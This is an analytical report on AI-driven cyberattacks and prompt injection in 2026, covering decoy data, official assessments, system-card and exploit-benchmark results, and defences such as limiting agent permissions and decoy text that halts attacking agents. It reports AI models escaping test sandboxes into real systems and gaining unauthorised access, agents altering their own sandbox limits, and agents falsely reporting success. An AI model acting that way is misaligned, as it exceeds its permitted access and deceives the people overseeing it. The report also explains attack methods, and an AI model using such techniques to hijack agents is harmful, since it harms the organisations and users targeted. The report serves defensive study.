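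VulnCheck runs real vulnerable systems as decoys, which record attacks directly instead of relying on victims to notice and report them. In the first half of 2026, these decoys recorded attacks using 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on the US government's official list of exploited flaws.

Decoys could in principle also show how many attacks come from AI agents. Neither VulnCheck's results nor Zero Day Clock's charts of decoy traffic include such an estimate, because both sort attacks by the flaw involved. To tell an agent from an ordinary script, researchers would have to look for behaviour like the quick correction in the JADEPUFFER case.

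Even a good estimate of agents' share of attempts on decoys would not measure their share of breaches. Simple scanning programs try the same few attacks on huge numbers of machines, so agents could make a tiny share of attempts and still be responsible for many successful intrusions. On the other hand, an agent that searches widely and noisily is more likely to run into a decoy than a careful person who has already picked a target, so decoy data could also overstate agents' share of breaches.

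### Official assessments in autumn 2026

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in its annual review, published on 3 November, of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. But Martin (2026) also reported, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. In a chapter of the review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges it highly likely that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks without fundamentally changing what attackers want.

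Three weeks later, the agency's tone was more urgent. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post of 24 November, covers attacks it had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how the agency linked them to AI. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used agent frameworks built for security testing. ARTEX was the most prominent, and the agency also named CAIRN and PentAGI. The link is fairly direct, because the agency says the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect. Martin gives no number of incidents, so it is impossible to say how large the "marked rise" was.

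The two British statements can both be true, because attackers who switch to agents can cause a rise in AI-assisted attacks without a matching rise in attacks overall. The vulnerability statistics may also omit much of what the NCSC is seeing. The NCSC's examples of weaknesses that agents can find in minutes include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs. Such mistakes are specific to one organisation and normally have no CVE number, so attacks that use them would not appear in any list of exploited CVEs.

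The NCSC sells no security products, though its review announced £130 million for AI-based defences. It said that the weaknesses were not new, that AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

In November, the FBI issued an alert tying attacks to a particular tool, ARTEX, which Martin says both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using. On 5 December it issued a wider warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The November alert is stronger evidence about AI because it names a tool that other investigators can look for. Neither alert gives a count that could be compared with previous years.

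Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose at least sevenfold, from fewer than 7 to about 52. The link to AI is weaker than in the British case, because many of the breaches are thought to involve AI but the total can't confirm this. There can also be more reports than attacks. If intruders break into one company that stores data for a hundred others, each of the hundred may have to file a report.

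All three assessments point to a change in the autumn, after the period covered by the most careful exploitation statistics, which makes them compatible with the nearly flat figures for the first half of the year. The agencies are in close contact and may share information and interpretations, so their agreement does not amount to three independent measurements.

### Counts of prompt injection

Vulnerability statistics are of little use for measuring prompt injection, because text planted on a web page or in an email is not a flaw in a program. Garrity found that 28 of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 were in AI products. In attacks through Langflow, intruders stole login details, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. But these were ordinary software flaws, which let attackers take control of a machine without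 deceiving a model.

Most numbers for prompt injection itself come from security companies' detections, which depend heavily on how much each company inspects. Check Point's July 2026 figures, for example, count detections without a denominator, such as the number of messages or requests its products examined. If a product flags 100 injections in a million requests one month and 200 in two million the next, detections have doubled but the rate per request is unchanged. The count would also rise if a new filter recognised more wording or a customer tested its own defences. Readers can calculate a rate per page from searches of the public web when the searchers publish how many pages they covered.

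A claim of a "340% increase" in prompt injection (4.4 times as many) is also widely repeated and is attributed to more than one source. Supporting it would require two counts, made in the same way, for two stated periods. Without them, the percentage can't be checked and should carry no weight as evidence of how fast the threat is growing.

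## Laboratory tests compared with what is seen in the field

Researchers can't calculate a success rate without knowing the number of attempts, which evidence from real attacks rarely includes. In a controlled test, they know which model they ran, how many times it tried and whether it succeeded. AI companies publish many such results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to the cards from September 2026, models seldom follow a single planted text, but an attacker who keeps trying succeeds more often. The same models can also build working exploits for many known flaws.

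### Prompt injection against current models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents with planted text. It keeps attacks that worked on several models and tries them on newer ones. A successful attack makes the agent take a harmful action that is hard to reverse, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

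Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for 1,804 prompt injection attacks in 37 scenarios. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. That chance was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen. For other companies' models, the attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 9.2% against the most resistant model and between 24% and 53% against most of them.

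OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a very similar set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are only roughly comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI ran the test with safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its defences against prompt injection but kept its filters against cyber and biological misuse.

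In OpenAI's own tests, 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generates these attacks with an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses the same approach to train its models to resist injection, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these percentages measure how often attempts succeed in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

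A fixed list of attacks is also a poor test of how a model handles an attacker who adapts. Anthropic therefore uses Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns which attack texts work. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. Gray Swan later built a stronger version for coding tasks, with longer training and more varied attacks. Anthropic has a separate test for agents that use a web browser, based on attacks that had worked on an older model.

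The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. "Safeguards" means programs that check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a filter that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
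| Coding, original attacker | 200 | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | On | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | Off | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Web browser | 10 | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

These rates were all measured on the same model, so a claim that a model "resists 99% of attacks" means little without the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

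The stronger coding attacker had a large advantage because it trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and each attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them. These are fair reasons not to treat 56.87% as a forecast, though an attacker could buy a popular product and practise on it in private.

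In the coding tests, when Fable 5.1's filters detect a request that might help a hacker, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard against misuse therefore seems to have made users easier to attack. However, the two models didn't receive comparable requests, because the filters determine which ones go to Opus 4.8, and these may contain the more dangerous attacks.

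These figures date from September, and both companies released newer models in November.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

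A low success rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can try often. But real attempts are not independent, so repetition helps the attacker less than it otherwise would. If every attempt by the original coding attacker had had an independent 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would have had less than one chance in 100 million of withstanding 200 attempts, yet 9 of the 40 did. VentureBeat reported a similar pattern for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Independent attempts would have reached that level after about eight.

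Repeated attempts on a hard target tend to fail for the same reason, and the same text sent twice to the same model will often get the same response. Attempts can also affect each other, because a defender who notices one may block the rest, and an attacker who learns why a text failed can write a better one.

Dependence also changes how the damage is distributed. Suppose someone sends one email to 100 users of the same assistant, and it has a 1% chance of compromising all of them and otherwise compromises none. The average number of victims is one, the same as if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working. A company with many users of one assistant should therefore worry more about one text that works on everybody than about a steady trickle of successful injections.

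### Tests of exploit development

Exploit tests differ most in how much help the model gets. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards switched off, using two public tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and two of its own. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has looser safeguards. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed ExploitGym with other universities and with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

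*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a different kind of task. A model had to find its own way into a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers had reviewed its security and had not planted a way in. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports the results.

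| Test | What the model received | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | 50 groups of known crashes | Mythos 5.1 | Working exploit in 245 of 250 trials |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and its fix | Mythos 5.1 | Full exploit in 222 of 410 runs |
| ExploitGym | A known flaw, the program's code and an input that triggers the flaw | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| OSS-Fuzz | An open-source program, with no hint about its flaws | Mythos 5.1 | Some flaw in 78.7% of trials, top score on 17 of about 830 targets |
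| Zero Energy | A simulated network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 tests |

The checks on success are mostly strict. ExploitBench uses programs to verify each stage of an exploit and repeats the check with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a fixed answer that happens to work once doesn't count. In the Firefox test, the exploit must copy a secret that the model could not otherwise reach. ExploitGym also requires a secret, then uses an AI judge to decide whether the exploit used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested was also the judge, which is a weakness. But a lenient judge could only misreport which flaw the model used, since the model still had to obtain the secret.

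The 98% success rate on Firefox overstates the danger because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would also have to get past. The sandbox contains the damage if a malicious page takes control of the part of the browser that runs the page's code. The 245 exploits came from only 50 groups of crashes, so they don't represent 245 different flaws.

OSS-Fuzz is the test closest to searching for zero-days, because the model has to find the flaw itself. Mythos 5.1 caused a crash or worse in almost four-fifths of trials, but it reached the top score, which requires taking control of what the program does next, on only about 2% of targets. The older Opus 5 found flaws just as often (79.4%) but reached the top score only 4 times, compared with 17 for Mythos 5.1. Recent progress on this test has therefore come from turning flaws into exploits, which used to require a lot of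 expert work.

The Zero Energy result is the strongest sign that a model can carry out a whole intrusion. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the 12th, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. All the tests used one simulated network, so they show that the newer models can reliably break into that network but don't show how many others they could enter.

OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can either produce working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Anthropic, using its own scale, had "yet to see novel offensive capability" in Mythos 5.1. These judgments don't contradict each other because the companies tested different models against different definitions.

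### The cost of an exploit

Anthropic's descriptions of these tests give limits on effort, such as 300 turns on ExploitBench and two or six hours on ExploitGym, but no price per exploit. A rough calculation shows why the success rate matters so much to the price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. If one attempt read 10 million tokens and wrote half a million (invented figures), it would cost $100. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

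- At 98%, as in the Firefox test: $100 ÷ 0.98 = about $102
- At 2%, as in OSS-Fuzz: $100 ÷ 0.02 = $5,000

Under these assumptions, exploits for known flaws would be cheap enough to produce in bulk, and even $5,000 would be a modest price for a valuable zero-day. Attackers using stolen accounts pay neither price. The calculation also leaves out the work of checking the results and finding victims.

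### Tests that reached real systems

Some models have broken into real systems during tests, so their abilities are not limited to artificial targets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a zero-day and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

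Anthropic then searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They were running without cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

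These cases are too few and too unusual to give a success rate, and no attacker was involved. But they are evidence that unrealistic tests are not the only reason for good test scores. In the OpenAI case, models used a zero-day and then entered a real company's systems, which is more than most attackers' agents in public reports have achieved.

### Found flaws and fixed flaws

By early November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 of the flaws that its models had found as fixed, about 0.6% of all the findings that VulnCheck counted and 3% of the public ones.

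Many of the other findings may be invalid or minor, and some maintainers may have made fixes that are missing from the ledger. But a person usually has to confirm each finding, then write and test a fix, and Anthropic's models can produce findings much faster than volunteers can do that work.

Attackers face a similar bottleneck. A list of possible flaws is of little use until someone works out which are real, which can be exploited and which victims run the affected software. But attackers need only one good flaw, while maintainers have to deal with all of them. Unfixed flaws also remain available to any attacker whose model can find them.

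### Why attackers achieve less than the tests suggest

For prompt injection, the gap between laboratory and field results partly reflects the quality of the attacks. Shade trains on its targets, whereas the texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected from the web were often crude and worked in only 1.6% of their trials. For exploits, attackers in the field mostly use known flaws and their agents often fail, and both findings need explaining.

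Weaker models are a good explanation for the failures. Exploit tests show large differences between models released months apart. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of Firefox trials, compared with 98.0% for Mythos 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every Zero Energy test. Knaithe's unsuccessful agent used a DeepSeek model in May, four months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Comparing attacks from the spring with test scores from the autumn therefore exaggerates the gap between laboratory and field results. This explanation would no longer apply if attackers got open-weight models as capable as those tested.

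The exploit tests ran without the provider safeguards that the public versions of the models have. These safeguards help keep attackers from using the best models' full capabilities. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's filters intervened so consistently in cyber tests that the model performed only about as well as the older Opus 4.8. Android Central reported that, at launch, the public version of GPT-6 Astra blocked exploit creation.

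The filters matter because the model's own refusals are less reliable. Without the extra filters, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious programming requests Anthropic gave it. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation, which attackers often make, somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Anthropic describes jailbreaking its safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", but a company may not notice every successful jailbreak. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before.

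The defenses on real targets explain less of the gap between laboratory and field results. Layers of protection do make the Firefox result hard to repeat against a complete browser, and real companies may have staff who notice an intruder and disconnect machines. But GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network whose designers had reviewed its security, and many real victims are less careful. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government got in partly through weak passwords, and an ordinary login requirement was enough to stop the ones knaithe used.

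The best explanation for attackers' use of known flaws is that old methods still work. An attacker has little reason to pay for a zero-day when thousands of organisations have not installed last month's fixes. A published fix also makes a model's task more like ExploitBench than OSS-Fuzz. None of this explains why attackers' agents fail to exploit known flaws.

The gap between laboratory results and field reports could look larger than it is, because investigators may find a quiet attack late, miss it entirely, or not notice AI's part in it. VulnCheck's figures up to June show no clear rise in flaws exploited on or before the day they were published, which is evidence against widespread use of AI-built zero-days in that period. The figures end before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1, so they can't rule out hidden use of models at that level since then.

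## How these attacks differ from conventional intrusions

Attackers who use AI to exploit software mostly get in through familiar weaknesses, but AI changes how much of the work people do and how long it takes. Prompt injection relies on a weakness that older software doesn't have, though the theft or sabotage that follows can be ordinary. Defenders can respond to AI-assisted exploitation largely by doing familiar work faster, but prompt injection requires them to change how they build and use AI agents.

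### Exploitation with and without AI

The right-hand column of this table describes only the few campaigns that investigators have reconstructed, which may not be typical.

| | Conventional intrusion | AI-assisted intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws used | Mostly known flaws and weak passwords, with some zero-days | Much the same |
| Speed | Often minutes to hours between the intruder's actions | Sometimes seconds between actions |
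| Targets at once | Scanners check thousands, but people can work on only a few | Agents can work on several different systems in parallel |
| Skill and labour | People adapt exploits and find their way through the network | People choose targets and set up the agents, which do much of the rest |
| Typical errors | Slips and careless reuse of servers or passwords | Exploits that don't work, false reports of success, badly chosen targets |
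| Traces | Skilled intruders blend in by using the victim's own tools | Usually noisy, but easy to confuse with a security test |

Nobody has published a controlled comparison of real intrusions with and without AI, and it may be too late to make one. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* takes its title from a remark John Hultquist of Google made in September 2026. If he is right, AI now plays a small part in most attacks called "conventional".

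These attacks differ most from conventional intrusions before the break-in, when attackers study targets and prepare exploits. On 21 October, fixes came out for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Otto reported that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Someone still has to find the few that work, though an AI agent can do some of that testing.

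These attacks differ much less from conventional intrusions in how they gain entry. The agents that attacked Taiwan's government got in through weak passwords and ordinary server flaws, and Tenable found that no single CVE accounted for the intrusion. A company that only checks its software against lists of CVEs could miss all of these weaknesses.

Once attackers are inside a network, the main difference is again speed. In one intrusion during the August campaign against PaperCut's print-management software, the attackers went from a first foothold to domain administrator within minutes, according to figures from the security company GreyNoise that Riley reported. A domain administrator controls the accounts and computers on a company's Windows network. GreyNoise believes the attackers used AI to build their exploits, but that doesn't show that an agent carried out the later steps. A prepared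 script can also be fast on a badly protected network.

An agent can be useful to an attacker even if it succeeds less often than a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled attacker needs ten hours for each target and gets into a quarter of them. In a 40-hour week, the attacker can try four targets and get into one. If an agent cuts the attacker's own work to half an hour per target but succeeds only 5% of the time, the attacker can try 80 targets in the same week and get into four. A low success rate in a reconstructed campaign is therefore only partly reassuring.

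Agents tend to be easy to detect. Skilled spies often "live off the land", using administrative tools already on the victim's network so their activity looks routine. Tenable estimates that the agents in the campaigns it studied did little of this, but warns that the agents' traffic closely resembles legitimate security testing. A security team may therefore easily notice the activity and still dismiss it as a test, unless it knows when its own testers are working.

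Tenable found that three unrelated attackers had similar abilities, which it attributes to the free tools they all used. A detection rule that recognises one popular framework may therefore catch many of its users, but this advantage may not last because attackers can customise the tools. Matthews reported that Google expects these attacks to become harder to detect.

### Whether speed changes the kind of threat

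Matthews quotes Hultquist as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". His comment was calmer than Google's announcement in November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Tenable calls the attackers' methods "additive, not transformative". In its view, AI agents now carry out the steps of an attack, but the entry methods, control servers and attackers' precautions are all commonplace.

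These statements are compatible because a new era doesn't have to mean new methods. Google's headline is about who directs an attack, Hultquist's comment is about which weaknesses attackers use, and Tenable's judgment is about the whole method.

Google's own count of exploited zero-days seems at odds with Hultquist's comment. The company counted 22 in August, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025, Otto reported. But the count gives every flaw the same weight, and attackers can use one old flaw in thousands of attacks. It also covers a single month and doesn't show whether AI found any of the flaws. One campaign can add more than one to the total, as in the PaperCut attacks, where intruders chained two zero-days together.

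Conventional attacks could also be fast. In 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, reached most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. But Slammer had only one method of attack, and it failed wherever that method didn't work. An AI agent can read an error message and try something else, as the one in the JADEPUFFER extortion case did. Agents therefore partly remove attackers' need to choose between a fast program and an adaptable person.

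For a defender, the effect of a faster attack depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a company installs every fix 14 days after its release:

- If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, the company is safe from it.
- If they need 15 days, it is still safe.
- If they need one day, it is exposed for 13 days.

Cutting the attackers' time from 30 days to 15 makes no difference to this company, but cutting it to one day makes its whole schedule too slow.

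*Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes tests in which Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for catching intruders, had ten AI models attack a realistic Amazon cloud account. The best of them took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the decoys gave defenders about eight minutes' warning. Few organisations can get a person to notice an alert, understand it and stop an intruder in that time, especially at night.

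Speed therefore makes these attacks different in kind where a defence depends on people having time to react, but not where it simply blocks the attack. In the knaithe campaign, which Unit 42 reconstructed, a login requirement stopped the agent and would have stopped a slower attacker just as well. The shift had also not reached most organisations by mid-2026, since the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had barely changed.

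Defenders who relied on having time to react now need to decide some responses in advance. For example, a company can let its security software suspend an account or disconnect a computer without waiting for approval. Google recommends automated defence and also sells it, but the shorter time available to respond is a reason to automate regardless of Google's commercial interest. With automatic responses, a false alarm can lock out staff, and an attacker might trigger one deliberately to cause disruption, so it makes sense to start with actions that are easy to reverse.

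### Faster fixes and stronger logins

The PaperCut campaign came four days after the flaws became public, usually too soon for a company that installs fixes once a month. But installing every fix immediately isn't practical, because fixes sometimes break other software and a company may have too many to test at once. Since attackers exploit only a small percentage of flaws, a company can start with systems reachable from the internet and flaws that attackers are known to be using. Even perfect patching would not have stopped the earliest PaperCut attacks, which began before the disclosure.

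Strong authentication, with a second check after the password, addresses the failure seen in Taiwan, where agents guessed passwords. Google's AI-written zero-day could bypass the second check on one tool but still needed a valid password, so both layers are necessary.

Companies also need to look for weaknesses without a CVE number, such as forgotten accounts and documents that reveal too much about internal systems. Some of the login information that the agents in Taiwan used has to be public for the services to work, so hiding it can only slow attackers down. Stronger passwords and correct settings on the systems behind the login page matter more.

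### Prompt injection compared with older attacks

Security specialists often explain prompt injection by comparing it with something they already know. Each comparison is partly right.

| | SQL injection | Phishing | Malicious code | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | A mistake in how a website talks to its database | A person's trust | The victim's computer running a harmful program | A model's inability to separate instructions from data |
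| Complete fix | Yes, keeping commands and data apart | None | Often possible by removing the program and closing its way in | None known |
| Whose permissions the attack uses | The website's database account | The deceived person's | Usually the account that runs the program | The AI agent's |
| What security tools can look for | Database commands in odd places | Suspicious senders, links and attachments | Known harmful files and unusual behaviour | Ordinary language, then actions the agent is allowed to take |

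SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types, such as a name, straight into an SQL command. A visitor who types part of a command instead may be able to read or change the whole database. Websites can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

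David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that the two have similar remedies. Unlike a database, a language model can't keep commands and data apart. Developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, but some risk will remain. David C advises that a language model may be unsuitable for the job if an organisation can't tolerate that risk.

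People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches before the attack became rare, after toolmakers built a complete remedy into their products as a safer default. David C fears a similar wave of prompt injection as companies add AI to most of their applications. Prompt injection may not decline in the same way, because it has no complete remedy for toolmakers to build in.

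Software makers can still block particular attack paths, as Microsoft did when it fixed the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot. Such a fix can stop data from leaving by one path, but the model can still treat a stranger's text as an instruction, so another path may work later.

Phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to people, is a closer comparison in some ways. Neither attack needs a software flaw, and both let the attacker use the access of the person or agent deceived. But multi-factor authentication, which limits the damage when a person gives away a password, does little against prompt injection because the agent is already logged in. The same text may also fool every copy of an assistant, whereas employees differ in what they find suspicious. However, a company can restrict an agent far more tightly than it could restrict an employee, for example by allowing it only to read invoices.

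Malicious code usually gives security tools a file to examine or an unfamiliar program to watch. An injected instruction may be a polite sentence in a normal document, which the agent follows using a tool it uses every day. The action looks legitimate in the records because the agent has permission to take it. Those security tools become useful again if the attacker moves on to conventional methods, as in the Cline case.

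### Limiting what an agent can do

In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to important data or systems. An assistant that searches a company's entire email or a programming agent that can publish software would be hard to justify under this advice.

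The Cline bot only had to sort bug reports, but it apparently gave an attacker a way to reach the release credentials. The agencies advise giving each agent only the access its task needs, with credentials that expire when the task is finished.

The agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical purchasing agent. A company gives the agent access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. To prevent this, the agencies want systems to check permission each time an agent uses a privilege.

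David C recommends a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's bug report could then do only what the stranger could have done. But an assistant that loses access to its user's files whenever it opens an outside email can't do some of the work people want it for.

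Separating untrusted content from powerful tools can recover some of that usefulness. For example, a model without tools could read a bug report and choose a label from a fixed list. An ordinary program would check that the label is on the list, and a second system with more access would receive only the label. An injection in the report could at worst produce a wrong label. This works well for sorting, but less well when the second system needs the report's details.

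Filters are a weaker form of separation. The agencies recommend filtering to catch injected instructions, but say it only partly reduces the risk. David C warns particularly against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Fixed limits on what the system can do are more dependable, since they still apply after an injection succeeds.

Human approval is most useful for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. In Zscaler's tests, four models paid a fraudulent licence fee using a simulated account with no spending limit. If the models had needed the user's approval, the user could have asked why a free program required a payment. But people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, so a company should reserve them for actions such as payments, deletions and sending data outside the company.

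The agent must not be able to decide when it needs approval. Attackers who altered Trivy's code-editor add-on started programmers' AI agents with relaxed permission checks, removing a step that might have stopped the attack. The agencies say system designers or operators should set the approval rules. An attacker who controls the user's computer may still be able to change them, so approval works better when a separate system enforces it.

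Some familiar controls also work less well with agents than with people. Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, warned about allow-lists, which name the commands a program may run, Poireault reported. In some injection attacks, the list helped the attacker because it already approved every command the attack needed. In others, an agent's own output changed the limits of the sandbox meant to contain it. Developers therefore need to consider what someone could do by combining permitted commands, and keep the sandbox's settings out of the agent's reach.

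Logging helps investigators explain an incident afterwards. Underhill and David C both suggest recording what the model reads and how it uses tools, and David C also suggests recording its full output. Failed attempts to use a tool deserve particular attention, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. The agencies also advise preventing agents from writing to the logs and having a person review any request to delete records before it is carried out. This would counter injections like the sample calendar invitation Proofpoint examined, which told the agent to remove the evidence. However, full logs are large and repetitive, and they will contain private material that needs its own protection.

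Many companies are not ready to do all this. Tenable cites a survey by Kiteworks, a data-security company, in which 63% of organisations could not restrict their agents to their intended purposes and 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving one. The joint guidance lists dozens of measures but doesn't rank them or estimate how much each would help. Limiting agents' permissions is a sensible place to start, because it reduces the damage whether an agent has been tricked, has made a mistake or is following a dishonest employee's orders.

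The same precautions apply to agents that defenders use. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in July that such systems are also open to prompt injection. A company that tries to keep up with attackers by handing its security response to an agent with wide powers may give those attackers a valuable new target.

### Decoy text that stops attackers' agents

Attackers' AI agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, which defenders can use against them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, a paper from October 2024, described a system called Mantis that set up a decoy server and put injected text into its replies to an attacking agent. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* collected 15 techniques for misleading, detecting or trapping such agents, most of which don't need prompt injection. Some could give defenders access to the machines an attacker is using, but this is legally risky, and the attacker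 may have hijacked those machines from innocent people.

Tracebit's version is more limited. It puts a short text in a decoy, such as a fake stored password, that an intruder would probably read but staff would have little reason to open. The text mentions a subject that triggers the safety rules of the attacker's model or its provider, so the agent often stops working. Reading the decoy also alerts the defender.

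Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper, reports 152 attack runs by five models in a test cloud account with about 300 resources and deliberate security mistakes. Adding a decoy reduced the share of runs in which the agents gained full administrator access from 57% to 5%, and the share in which they completed at least one of ten possible attacks from 91% to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker in the test, gained administrator access in 93% of its runs without the decoy and in none with it.

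These effects are large, but each model had few runs. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 with the decoy, and no successes in 15 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%. The comparison runs had no decoys. A third set, with a decoy that held harmless text, would have shown how much of the effect came from the wording.

The test also made the agents more likely to find the decoy, because Tracebit told them to explore the whole account and do as much as they could. An attacker who wants one particular file might never open the decoy.

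The method also depends on the attacker using a model with safety rules. Tracebit had not tested models whose users had removed those rules. If the provider's filter causes the refusal, an attacker could avoid it by running an open-weight model privately, and Google's exploit_agent already used some locally run models. Attackers can also program their agents to skip suspicious text or restart after a refusal. But they would have trouble recognising every wording, for the same reason that defenders can't block every injection.

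Tracebit acknowledges that attackers will adapt and that the decoy text could interrupt a company's own AI systems. It suggests choosing wording that affects other companies' models more than the defender's own, and putting it where legitimate agents rarely look. Tracebit now offers the feature to customers. Its published results come from its own test account and do not yet include a case of decoy text stopping a real attacker.
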